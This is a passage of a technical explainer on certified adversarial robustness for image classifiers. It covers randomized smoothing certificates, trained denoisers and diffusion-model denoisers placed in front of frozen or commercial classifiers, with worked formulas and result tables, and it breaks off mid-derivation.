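# Denoised smoothing and diffusion models for certifying pretrained classifiers

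## Background: smoothing certificates, diffusion models and why ordinary classifiers need a denoiser

Denoised smoothing proves that no sufficiently small change to an input can change an image classifier's answer, without retraining the classifier. It uses randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. The share of copies that agree determines how large a change the answer can withstand. Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so denoised smoothing first passes each copy through a denoiser, a network that removes noise. The most successful denoisers for this purpose have been diffusion models, which are networks built to generate images.

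Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a deliberately computed perturbation, too small for a person to notice, could change a network's prediction almost at will. They called images altered in this way adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy observed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that networks tend to misclassify such images with high confidence.

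Let x be an image, represented as a list of colour values between 0 and 1, and let δ be the list of changes to those values. The size of the change is measured by the ℓ2 norm of δ, its ordinary Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ2 ball of radius ε around x contains every image within distance ε of x, and a classifier is robust at x if it returns the same label throughout the ball. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) note in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* that modern undefended classifiers often have an accuracy near zero against perturbations of length 0.5.

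Most defences are empirical. The best known is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and adds them to the training set. Tests of such a defence can show only that certain attacks failed, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed sound. *Position* (2025), a paper on the state of research into adversarial attacks, still counts small perturbations as a "toy" problem on which progress has been slow, often because of lax evaluation. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within some radius changes the classifier's answer. In 2019, the methods that could determine exactly whether such a perturbation exists had to analyse the network's internals, and they had not scaled past networks of about 100,000 activations,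 far too small for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Randomized smoothing avoids this limit because it uses only the network's outputs.

### The smoothed classifier and its certificate

Smoothing turns any classifier f, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier g. For an image x, g returns the label that f outputs most often when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the chosen noise level, is added to every colour value of x. In symbols, g(x) is the class c that maximises the probability that f(x + noise) = c. In effect, f votes on infinitely many noisy copies of x, and g returns the class with the most votes, even without a majority.

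Earlier work had already shown that such a vote brings a guarantee with it, first by way of differential privacy and then with tools from information theory, but both guarantees understated the true robustness. Cohen and colleagues found the exact one. Let pA be the probability that f returns the winning class on a noisy copy of x, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then g returns the same class for every image closer to x than

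R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here R is the certified radius and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.841 becomes 1, 0.977 becomes 2 and 0.9987 becomes 3.

The intuition is geometric. The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and an attacker who adds δ to the image moves the whole cloud by δ. The base classifier divides the space of images into regions, one for each label, and the winning region holds a share pA of the cloud. How much of that share can the attacker destroy with a move of a given length? Nothing is known about the shape of the region, so the answer has to cover the worst shape, which turns out to be very simple: a half-space with a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the move. In that case x lies σΦ⁻¹(pA) from the boundary,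 and after a move of length r the region holds a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) of the cloud. That share stays above one half until r reaches σΦ⁻¹(pA). If all the other classes together count as a single opponent, so that pB = 1 − pA, the formula shrinks to this one-sided form:

R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

Nearly all practical work uses the one-sided form because it requires estimating only one probability, but its certificates can be weaker. If the top class receives 45% of the votes and no other class receives more than 10%, the two-sided formula gives a radius of 0.58σ, whereas the one-sided form gives no certificate because the top class lacks a majority.

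Cohen and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight. For any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same pA and pB has a smoothed version that changes its answer. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires knowing more about f than its vote shares. The theorem makes no assumptions about f, which can be a network of any size or design and can even be random. This means that a denoiser and classifier together can serve as f.

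The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier g, so getting the protection requires running the vote rather than querying the original classifier f once. It also guarantees only that g's prediction stays the same within the certified radius, and a wrong label can have a large radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at ε, the share of test images that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε.

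### Estimating the vote from samples

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates it. It first runs a small batch of noisy copies, typically 100, through the base classifier and takes the most frequent label as its candidate. Then it draws a fresh, much larger batch, commonly 10,000 or 100,000 copies, and counts how often the candidate appears. Reusing the first batch would bias the estimate upward, because the candidate was chosen for its high count there. From the new count, the procedure calculates a lower confidence bound on pA, usually the Clopper–Pearson bound for binomial proportions, which exceeds the true value with a probability of at most 0.001. If the bound is above one half, the procedure uses it in the one-sided formula to calculate a radius. Otherwise it abstains, and the image counts as a failure. Sampling is the only source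 of uncertainty in the certificate, and for each image the chance that it produces a wrong radius is at most one in a thousand.

Predicting a label without certifying a radius takes less computation, but the procedure can also abstain. It compares the counts of the two most common labels and abstains if the gap could be due to chance. Cohen and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with σ = 0.25, and it abstained on 12% of images when using 100 noisy copies per image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can raise these rates by moving an image close to the edge of its certified ball, where the leading class gets barely more than half of the votes.

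The vote must count every noisy copy of the image. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) examines systems that discard some copies, such as those on which the classifier is unsure, and compute the vote among the rest. If a system discards nine copies in ten and one label wins nine tenths of the remainder, that label's share appears to be 0.9 but is only 0.09 of all copies, which is the share the theorem requires. The proportion discarded can also change as the image changes. In a one-dimensional example from the paper, the mistaken calculation certifies a radius of 0.19, although the answer changes at 0.1. The paper also reports real label changes inside such radii for a published filter. Processing each copy after the noise is added does not cause this problem if every copy is kept.

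Sampling also puts a ceiling on the radius. Suppose that every one of n noisy copies gets the same label. The true pA might be exactly 1, which would make the radius infinite, but n agreeing votes cannot establish that. The best available lower bound at an error probability of 0.001 is 0.001^(1/n), and the largest radius that the procedure can return is

R_max = σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)).

With σ = 0.25 and n = 100 the bound on pA is 0.933, which lies 1.5 standard deviations out, and the ceiling is 0.375. Ten thousand copies raise it to 0.80 and a hundred thousand to 0.95. A million would bring only about 1.09. More noise is a much cheaper way to lift the ceiling than more samples, because R_max is proportional to σ:

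| Noisy copies, all with the same label | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |

The ceiling explains why certified accuracy in published results declines gradually with the radius and then drops abruptly to zero. In the ImageNet results of Carlini and colleagues, who used 10,000 copies, certified accuracy is exactly zero at radius 1.0 for σ = 0.25 and at radius 2.0 for σ = 0.5, because those radii are above the ceiling for any classifier.

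When nearly all noisy copies receive the same label, even a few disagreements sharply reduce the certified radius. With σ = 0.25 and 10,000 copies, the radius is 0.80 if all copies agree, about 0.55 if 99% agree, and about 0.31 if 90% agree. A base classifier that is merely good on noisy images will therefore produce modest certificates, because large ones require near-perfect consistency.

The noise level is therefore a compromise. To certify a radius of 0.5, the winning label needs about 97.7% of the votes at σ = 0.25, 84% at σ = 0.5 and 69% at σ = 1.0, but more noise makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet classifier for each level. After smoothing, their accuracy on unperturbed images, called clean accuracy, was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.0. The σ = 0.25 classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. Only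 the σ = 1.0 classifier could certify a radius of 3.0, where its certified accuracy was 12%.

### What a radius means in pixels

A radius of 0.5 allows an attacker to change every colour value in an image slightly or a few values a lot. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values. If an attacker spreads a perturbation of length 0.5 evenly over all of them, each changes by 0.5/√150,528, or about 0.0013. Image files store colour values in steps from 0 to 255, and 0.0013 is about a third of one step. An attacker limited to whole steps could change about 16,000 values by one step each. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a perturbation of length 1.0 could change a single pixel by the full 255 steps, ten by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8.

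Much of the literature on attacks instead uses the ℓ∞ norm, which limits how much any one value can change but allows every value to change by that much. A common budget for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes, is 8/255. Changing all 3,072 values by that amount gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74. For ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255, which is also the budget the classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained for. On a 224 by 224 image, it gives an ℓ2 length of about 6.1. An ℓ2 certificate covering that whole budget would need a noise level of at least 1.6, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, even with 100,000 unanimous votes. The certificates in this field therefore do not cover the full range of ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet that adversarial training aims at, but they do cover every change within a much smaller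 set.

The smoothing noise is much larger than the adversarial change it guards against. At σ = 0.25 the typical change to one colour value is 64 steps out of 255, and the noise as a whole has an ℓ2 length of about 97 on an ImageNet image, roughly two hundred times the radius of 0.5 that it helps to certify. These large random changes mask the small malicious one. The formula for R does not contain the number of pixels, so a fixed radius may mean less on a larger image. This is partly offset because a larger image remains recognisable under more noise, since neighbouring pixels carry much the same information and their noise partly averages out. For example, shrinking an image fourfold in each direction by averaging blocks of 16 pixels cuts the noise level to a quarter.

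### Why an ordinary classifier fails under noise

Smoothing an off-the-shelf classifier without changing it gives valid certificates, because the theorem accepts any base classifier, but they are nearly useless. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Denoised Smoothing* with a frozen ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 4%, compared with 52% for the same design trained on noisy images (Cohen and colleagues had reported 49% for their own such classifier). The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at four radii, with the clean accuracy of the smoothed classifier in brackets. The clean accuracies vary within a row because Salman and colleagues chose the best noise level for each radius.

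| Base classifier | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, frozen ResNet-50 | 32 (49) | 4 (12) | 2 (12) | 0 (0) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 trained on noise | 62 (70) | 52 (70) | 45 (62) | 39 (62) |
| CIFAR-10, frozen ResNet-110 | 7 (10) | 3 (9) | 0 (9) | 0 (16) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 trained on noise | 59 (77) | 45 (77) | 31 (65) | 21 (65) |

On CIFAR-10, the frozen network is no more accurate than random guessing (10%). These classifiers fail on the noise itself, even without an adversarial perturbation, so pA is small and the result is a small radius or an abstention.

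Ordinary classifiers are unreliable on noisy images because they were trained on clean ones. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, almost all noisy copies of an image x lie in a thin shell at a distance of about σ√150,528 from x, far from anything that resembles a photograph. Cohen and colleagues describe natural images and their noisy versions as having virtually no overlap at moderately high noise levels. A network trained on clean images has seen no examples from this shell, so there is no reason to expect its labels there to be right. Newer and larger models can't be relied on to fix this by themselves. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta on nine categories of everyday edits, such as JPEG compression and brightness changes, and found that the models were generally not robust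 even to these.

Training the classifier on noisy images solves the problem, but it requires a new training run for every noise level and is impossible for someone who can only query a commercial model. The alternative is to leave the classifier unchanged and denoise the noisy copies so that they resemble the clean images it was trained on. How well this works depends on the quality of the denoiser.

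### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to generate images by learning to undo noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version on which most later work builds. It starts from a fixed recipe for ruining an image in T small steps, with T = 1,000 in their experiments. There is no need to carry out the steps one at a time, because a single formula gives the result after any number t of them:

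x_t = √α_t·x + √(1−α_t)·noise,

where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The number α_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. Early on x_t is the image with a little grain. At the end, under Ho and colleagues' schedule, the image enters with a weight of only about 0.006, and x_t is to all appearances pure noise. The formula differs from the noise of randomized smoothing only in that it also shrinks the image, so after a rescaling each smoothing noise level corresponds to some timestep t. (Ho and colleagues write ᾱ_t for the quantity called α_t here, and they scale colour values from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, which doubles every distance.)

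Training is plain regression. Each round takes an image x from the training set, picks a timestep t at random, draws some noise and mixes the two by the formula. The network receives x_t and t and has to output the noise. Its loss is the squared difference between the output and the noise that actually went in. One network thus learns to handle every noise level from slight to overwhelming. Predicting the noise may seem a roundabout way to denoise, but it amounts to the same thing as predicting the image, since x_t is known and the formula can be solved for x:

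estimate of x = (x_t − √(1−α_t)·predicted noise)/√α_t.

To generate a new picture, the model runs the process backwards, which is called reverse diffusion. It starts with pure noise at t = T. At each step it calls the network once to estimate the clean image, moves the current noisy image a little way towards that estimate, and adds a small amount of fresh noise to give the image for timestep t − 1. After a thousand steps, the picture is clean. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how the early steps settle the overall composition and the later ones the detail. The same procedure can start from a noisy photograph, at the timestep that matches its noise. The first network call already gives an estimate of the clean image, so one can stop there and use it.

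Training with squared-error loss pushes the first estimate towards the average of all the clean images that could have produced x_t, each weighted by its probability, because this average has the lowest expected squared error. Suppose that a noisy image is equally compatible with two clean ones, and that a certain pixel is black (0) in one and white (1) in the other. A network that outputs either value is off by 1 half the time, so its expected squared error is 1/2. If it outputs the grey value 1/2 instead, the expected squared error is 1/4, the lowest possible. Statisticians call the weighted average the minimum mean-squared-error estimator, and *Random Walks with Tweedie* (2024) points out that a well-trained denoising network approximates it.

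The average is a good substitute for the original when there is little noise, because the candidates are nearly identical. Under heavy noise, the candidates may differ in texture, in outline and, with enough noise, in what they depict, so their average is a blur. Reverse diffusion would turn the blur into one sharp picture, but the detail it adds may not have been in the original.

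## Denoised smoothing in 2020: training a denoiser for a frozen classifier

Salman and colleagues built the first system that gives a pretrained image classifier a useful certificate without changing the classifier. They train a separate network, the denoiser, and place it in front of the classifier. They designed it for companies that sell image classification through an API, an online interface that takes an image and returns labels, and want to offer a robust version without maintaining and retraining a second model. They also designed it for customers who want robust answers but have no access to the model behind the API. They called the method black-box smoothing in *Black-box Smoothing* (2020), then renamed it denoised smoothing before the paper appeared at NeurIPS that year.

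### Why the certificate covers the whole pipeline

Let D be the denoiser and f the frozen classifier. To classify an image x, the system makes many noisy copies, runs each through D, passes the result to f and takes a vote:

g(x) = the class c that maximises the probability that f(D(x + noise)) = c.

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues makes no assumptions about the base classifier, so it applies to D followed by f, with the same formula for the radius. Any certificate remains valid even if D denoises poorly or not at all, but a poor denoiser lowers the winning label's share of the vote, which shrinks the radius or makes the procedure abstain.

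The attacker changes the image first, then the system adds noise, and then the denoiser runs, so the denoiser is part of the base classifier. If the system denoised the image before adding noise, the theorem would guarantee robustness only to small changes in the denoised image. A small change to the original could still change the denoised image a lot.

As with any smoothed classifier, the guarantee applies only to the result of the vote, not to f alone or to a single pass through D and f. A provider that wants to offer certified answers therefore has to run the vote for every request.

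Earlier defences had also put denoisers in front of classifiers, but to remove the adversarial perturbation itself. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) trained one that won first place in a defence competition at NIPS (now NeurIPS). Stronger attacks soon broke it, along with the other image-cleaning defences of the time. An attacker can study such a denoiser and look for a perturbation that it fails to remove.

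A denoiser for randomized smoothing has an easier task, because the defender chooses the noise and so knows its distribution. The attacker can only shift the image before the system adds the noise, and the theorem limits the effect of that shift. Salman and colleagues describe this as turning adversarial defence into Gaussian denoising. The argument also applies to norms other than ℓ2. For example, smoothing with Laplace noise gives certificates in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), and the denoiser would then have to train on images with Laplace noise.

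PixelDP, the defence that first derived a smoothing certificate from differential privacy, was a partial forerunner of this idea. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records. Differential privacy limits how much a change in the records can alter the output distribution of a randomised computation, and any further processing of that output preserves the limit. They could therefore put the noise inside a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, and stack it in front of Inception-v3, a large pretrained ImageNet classifier. They then fine-tuned Inception-v3 for 20,000 steps while keeping the autoencoder fixed. The combined model had a certified accuracy of 60% at a radius of 0.1, but its ordinary accuracy was 8.5 percentage points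 lower than without the defence.

Lecuyer and colleagues used the autoencoder mainly to avoid training a large network from scratch. They trained it only to reproduce images, then adapted the classifier to its output. Salman and colleagues instead kept the classifier fixed and adapted the denoiser to it.

### Training objectives

Salman and colleagues train a separate denoiser for each noise level and compare several training objectives. The simplest is the mean squared error, or MSE, which is standard in image denoising:

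L_MSE = average of ‖D(x + noise) − x‖².

The average is over the training images and random draws of the noise. This objective requires no labels or classifier, so one MSE denoiser can work with any classifier that takes the same kind of image.

Even a small pixel error left by the denoiser can be enough to change an ordinary classifier's label. Liao and colleagues had already seen this with adversarial noise, where the small errors left by their pixel-trained denoisers grew from layer to layer inside the classifier until the label was wrong. They then compared the classifier's outputs on the clean and denoised images instead of comparing the pixels.

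The stability objective of Salman and colleagues applies a similar idea to Gaussian noise. It uses the label f(x) that the frozen classifier gives the clean image, and trains the denoiser so that the classifier gives the same label to the denoised copies:

L_Stab = average of CE(F(D(x + noise)), f(x)).

F is the same classifier as f, but it returns a probability for each class instead of only the top label. CE is the cross-entropy, which here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that F assigns to the label f(x). The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

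This loss is directly connected to the certificate. When the loss on a noisy copy is below ln 2 (about 0.69), F gives f(x) more than half of the probability, so the copy votes for f(x). Since the loss is never negative, an image with an average loss of 0.07 must get at least about 90% of its votes for f(x). The squared error gives no such guarantee, because two images can be close in pixel values and still receive different labels.

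A third option, which Salman and colleagues call STAB+MSE, trains a denoiser on the squared error first and then fine-tunes it on the stability objective. They also tried a variant that replaces the classifier's own label with the true label y:

L_Clf = average of CE(F(D(x + noise)), y).

The true-label variant performed about as well as the stability objective and sometimes slightly worse, so the paper kept the stability objective, which also works with unlabelled images. However, if f mislabels a clean image, the stability objective trains the denoiser to preserve the wrong label.

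Salman and colleagues used two existing denoiser designs, DnCNN and MemNet, and a wider version of DnCNN. Only the basic DnCNN fit in their GPUs' memory on ImageNet. Training from scratch on the stability objective (STAB) took 600 passes through the training set on CIFAR-10, compared with 90 for mean squared error (MSE). It required too much computation on ImageNet, so the ImageNet results come only from MSE and STAB+MSE denoisers.

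On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, denoisers trained from scratch on the stability objective gave the best certificates. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues tested three frozen classifiers. When the denoiser was trained with the classifier it would protect, STAB+MSE beat plain MSE for all three classifiers at every noise level.

### Training with and without access to the classifier

Training on the stability objective requires knowing how a small change in the denoised image would change the classifier's output. In the white-box setting, the defender has the classifier's weights and can calculate this by backpropagation, which passes derivatives back through f and into D. The defender then updates only D's weights.

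In the black-box setting, the defender can send images to the classifier and see its predictions but cannot compute its derivatives. Salman and colleagues therefore train the denoiser on surrogates, other pretrained classifiers whose weights they have, and then attach it to the black-box classifier. This succeeds only if a denoiser that works with the surrogates also works with a classifier not used in its training.

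On CIFAR-10, the hidden classifier was a ResNet-110, and the surrogates were 14 other networks, including several residual networks, VGG, DenseNet and MobileNet. With stability training from scratch, using one surrogate instead of 14 made the denoiser transfer much less well, especially at high noise levels. With STAB+MSE, one surrogate worked about as well as 14. Salman and colleagues therefore used only one on ImageNet, where they protected a ResNet-50 with a denoiser fine-tuned on either a ResNet-18 or a ResNet-34, with roughly the same result.

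The ImageNet experiment is a mild test of transfer. The surrogate and the hidden classifier belonged to the same family of designs, came from the same software library, and sorted images into the same 1,000 classes. A defender who knows nothing about a hidden model can't count on such a close match.

### Certified accuracy

The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at six radii. The certificates with denoisers use 10,000 noisy copies of each image. Salman and colleagues treat the results for classifiers trained on noise as an upper limit, since this training can change the whole classifier.

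| Base classifier | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 trained on noise | 62 | 52 | 45 | 39 | 34 | 29 |
| ImageNet, frozen ResNet-50, white-box denoiser | 50 | 33 | 20 | 14 | 11 | 6 |
| ImageNet, frozen ResNet-50, black-box denoiser | 48 | 31 | 19 | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 trained on noise | 59 | 45 | 31 | 21 | 18 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10, frozen ResNet-110, white-box denoiser | 56 | 41 | 28 | 19 | 16 | 13 |
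| CIFAR-10, frozen ResNet-110, black-box denoiser | 45 | 20 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 10 |

Each entry is the best result over the noise levels and denoisers that Salman and colleagues tried, so no single system achieves a whole row. For example, the white-box ImageNet system that reaches 50% at radius 0.25 has a clean accuracy of 67%, while the one that reaches 14% at radius 1.0 has a clean accuracy of 38%.

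The denoiser greatly improves certified accuracy. Without one, the frozen ResNet-50 reached only 4% at radius 0.5, and the frozen ResNet-110 reached only 7% at radius 0.25.

On CIFAR-10, the white-box denoiser's certified accuracy is within four points of that of a classifier trained on noise at every radius. At radius 0.25, it is 56% against 59%. The example that Salman and colleagues published with their code certifies 500 test images, and in a sample of that size a percentage near 50 has a standard error of about two points. One reason for the close match may be that D and f together form one deep network whose front part learns from noisy images while the rest stays fixed, which is similar to training a whole classifier on noise.

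On ImageNet the gap is much wider, at 19 points for a radius of 0.5 and 25 points for a radius of 1.0. The results for smaller classifiers suggest that the denoiser was the bottleneck. The next table gives certified accuracy at radius 0.5 for three residual networks of increasing size:

| ImageNet classifier | Trained on noise | White-box denoiser | Black-box denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 36 | 29 | 26 |
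| ResNet-34 | 44 | 32 | 32 |
| ResNet-50 | 52 | 33 | 31 |

For classifiers trained on noise, each step up in size adds eight points. With a denoiser in front, the step from ResNet-34 to ResNet-50 adds one point in the white-box setting and subtracts one in the black-box setting. A better classifier helps little if the denoiser has already destroyed the detail it needs. Salman and colleagues did not claim to have used the best available denoisers and expected that better ones might improve their results, as diffusion models did two years later.

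The black-box results on CIFAR-10 are weaker than they look in the table. Certified accuracy is 20% at radius 0.5, half the white-box figure, and the best system at radius 0.75 has a clean accuracy of only 21%. A classifier that answered "cat" for every image would have a certified accuracy of 10% at every radius below the sampling ceiling, because a tenth of the test images show cats, and the black-box system does no better at radius 1.5. On ImageNet, constant guessing would be right for only 0.1% of images, so even the 4% at that radius reflects real recognition.

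Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, object that using surrogates is not truly black-box, because choosing suitable ones requires knowing the hidden model's type and purpose. Someone without medical expertise, for instance, would struggle to choose a surrogate for a medical classifier. Zhang, Yao and colleagues instead train the denoiser using only queries to the hidden model. The basic technique is to change the classifier's input slightly in many random directions, measure how much the loss changes in each, and average the results to estimate the derivative that backpropagation would have computed.

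A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a derivative estimate from far fewer directions is very noisy. With 192 directions, the certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 5%, compared with 30% when Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of system with true derivatives. They then added an autoencoder, which compresses the image into a much shorter code and expands it again, between the denoiser and the classifier. Estimating derivatives for the short code takes far fewer queries. This raised certified accuracy at radius 0.25 to 55%, from 19% for the direct version.

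That is ten points above the surrogate method's 45% at the same radius, but the two papers' figures are only roughly comparable. Zhang and colleagues obtained 30% with true derivatives, well below the 41% that Salman and colleagues report for white-box training at radius 0.5. Still, the result indicates that much of the accuracy lost in the black-box setting on CIFAR-10 was avoidable and came from using surrogates. *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser* (2023) also relied only on queries but used a different denoiser design.

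### Better certificates from worse-looking images

The denoisers that give the best certificates do not produce the best-looking images. Salman and colleagues show a picture of an elephant under heavy noise (σ = 1.0) after two kinds of denoising. The MSE denoiser returns the more natural image, while the STAB+MSE denoiser leaves strange artefacts but gives better certificates.

The difference comes from the training objectives. Under heavy noise, training on squared error leads to blurred images, which a classifier trained on sharp photographs may not recognise. Under the stability objective, any output that the classifier labels "elephant" with high probability scores well, even if it wouldn't convince a person, so the denoiser can learn to produce patterns that the classifier responds to strongly.

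Such patterns do not weaken the certificate, which depends only on the labels of the noisy copies. But some may affect only the classifier that guided the denoiser's training, and those would not help another classifier. This probably explains why stability training from scratch needed 14 surrogates, since a pattern that works on 14 different networks is more likely to work on a new one. STAB+MSE starts from a denoiser that already reproduces images faithfully and changes it only briefly, which would explain why one surrogate was enough.

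### Certifying four commercial image services

Salman and colleagues also tested the method on four commercial services whose models were secret: Microsoft's Azure Computer Vision, Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition and Clarifai. Each service returns labels with confidence scores, and the researchers took the highest-scoring label as the answer. They estimated the radius for 100 random ImageNet validation images, using 100 noisy copies of each, mainly at σ = 0.25.

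They compared the bare services with two kinds of DnCNN denoiser: one trained on ImageNet with squared error alone, and a STAB+MSE denoiser with a ResNet-18, ResNet-34 or ResNet-50 as its surrogate. Both kinds gave higher certified accuracy than the bare service in all four cases, and the stability-trained denoisers generally did best. This is a harder test of transfer than the ImageNet test, because they knew nothing about the services' designs or training data, and the services used different labels from the surrogates. The comparison slightly favours the stability-trained denoisers, since the main results show the best of the three surrogates for each service.

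In this experiment, "certified accuracy" instead measures how often the smoothed system provably keeps the service's original answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The services use their own labels, which do not match ImageNet's, so the experiment's script, Microsoft's *certify api*, sends each clean image to the service once and uses the top label as the truth. Any change of wording also counts as a disagreement in the vote. If a service's top label alternates between "elephant" and "mammal" across noisy copies, the two labels split the vote, although both are correct.

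Budget kept the number of queries small. The example commands in *Certify online Vision API* (2020), the instructions that accompany the code, use 20 noisy copies of each image to choose the candidate label and 100 more to bound its share of the vote. For 100 images, that makes 12,000 paid queries to one service for a single denoiser and noise level.

With 100 copies, the sampling ceiling limits the radius to 0.375 at σ = 0.25, however good the denoiser is. Below that ceiling, the small sample demands much stronger agreement:

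| Result at σ = 0.25 | Agreement needed, 100 copies | Agreement needed, 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Any certificate at all | 66% | about 52% |
| Radius of 0.25 | 95% | about 85% |

Many failures in the experiment may therefore come from having too few queries rather than from a fragile pipeline. Salman and colleagues tested this on Azure with 1,000 copies per image and the MSE denoiser, and certified accuracy rose. The results are also uncertain because the experiment used only 100 images, which gives a percentage near 50 a standard error of five points.

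The experiment showed that an outsider can certify a commercial model whose internals are hidden, but only for small perturbations and with 100 or more queries per image. The certificate holds only while the service stays the same, so if the provider replaces the model, the customer has to run the queries again.

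## Certifying ImageNet with an off-the-shelf diffusion model in 2022

*Provable Defense by Denoised Smoothing with Learned Score Function* (Lee, 2021) was the first paper to use an image-generating network as the denoiser. It put a score network, a close relative of the diffusion model, in front of a frozen ResNet-50 and reached 41% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, up from the 33% that Salman and colleagues had reached with their own denoiser. A year later, Carlini and colleagues reached 71% by combining a diffusion model with a much more accurate classifier, using publicly released versions of both without further training.

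### Denoising with a score function

Noisy images are more common in some parts of image space than in others. If p_σ(y) is the probability density of noisy images at a point y, the score is the gradient of log p_σ(y), which points in the direction where the density rises fastest. A score network learns to estimate this gradient. To generate a picture, it starts from noise and takes many small steps guided by the score. Lee used one large step to denoise:

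estimate of x = y + σ²·score(y).

A short calculation shows why this is the right length for the step. Gaussian noise spreads each clean image x into a bell-shaped cloud centred on x. The density p_σ(y) is the sum of the heights of all these clouds at y, each weighted by how common its image is. When y moves, the height of each cloud changes at a rate of (x − y)/σ² times its current height. Adding up the changes and dividing by p_σ(y) gives

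score(y) = (m(y) − y)/σ²,

where m(y) is the average of all the clean images that could have produced y, weighted by their probability. Multiplying by σ² and adding y leaves m(y), the same minimum mean-squared-error estimate that a diffusion model's first network call approximates. The two kinds of network differ mainly in how they express the answer: on the same scale, the noise that a diffusion model predicts is −σ times the score.

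Salman and colleagues had trained a separate denoiser for every noise level. Lee trained one score network per dataset, on 20 levels evenly spaced from 0.05 to 1.0. The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent. All results use a ResNet-50 classifier, and those for the two denoisers use 10,000 noisy copies.

| System | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
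| Frozen classifier, white-box denoiser of Salman and colleagues | 50 | 33 | 20 | 14 | 11 | 6 |
| Frozen classifier, Lee's score network | 56 | 41 | 30 | 24 | 17 | 11 |
| Classifier trained on noise, no denoiser | 62 | 52 | 45 | 39 | 34 | 29 |

Lee's network was trained without a classifier, yet it did better at every radius than denoisers that Salman and colleagues had tuned to this classifier. On CIFAR-10 it was slightly ahead up to radius 0.5, level at 0.75 and 1.0, and behind at 1.25 and 1.5. Lee also found that more accurate classifiers gave better certificates, and attributed this to the denoiser not having adapted to any one classifier. A multi-step version handled Laplace and uniform noise with the same network.

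Carlini and colleagues credit Lee with the first study of this connection but say it brought no significant gain in accuracy, probably because the generative models of the time were too weak. That understates the ImageNet result, a gain of five to ten points, although a classifier trained on noise was still much more accurate.

### Matching the smoothing noise to a timestep

By their own account, Carlini and colleagues needed no new technical ideas, and their method fits in fewer than 15 lines of code. They call it diffusion denoised smoothing, or DDS. The one complication is that randomized smoothing and diffusion models add noise in slightly different ways. Smoothing produces x + σ·noise, while a diffusion model expects √α_t·x + √(1−α_t)·noise, together with the number t. Multiplying the smoothed copy by √α_t gives the image the right weight. The noise then has the right weight too if σ√α_t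 = √(1−α_t), or

σ² = (1−α_t)/α_t.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Solve this equation for the timestep t. The answer depends only on σ, so one calculation serves for all images.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the image and multiply the result by √α_t.
3. Call the diffusion model once, with the scaled image and t, and compute its estimate of the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate with the frozen classifier and record the label.
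5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for all the noisy copies, count the labels, and calculate the radius by the usual procedure.

As in the denoised smoothing of 2020, the certificate covers the whole pipeline, here including the scaling.

The equation needs σ on the diffusion model's own colour scale, which usually runs from −1 to 1. Converting x to 2x − 1 doubles the noise. In terms of the usual σ, the condition becomes 4σ² = (1−α_t)/α_t, which gives

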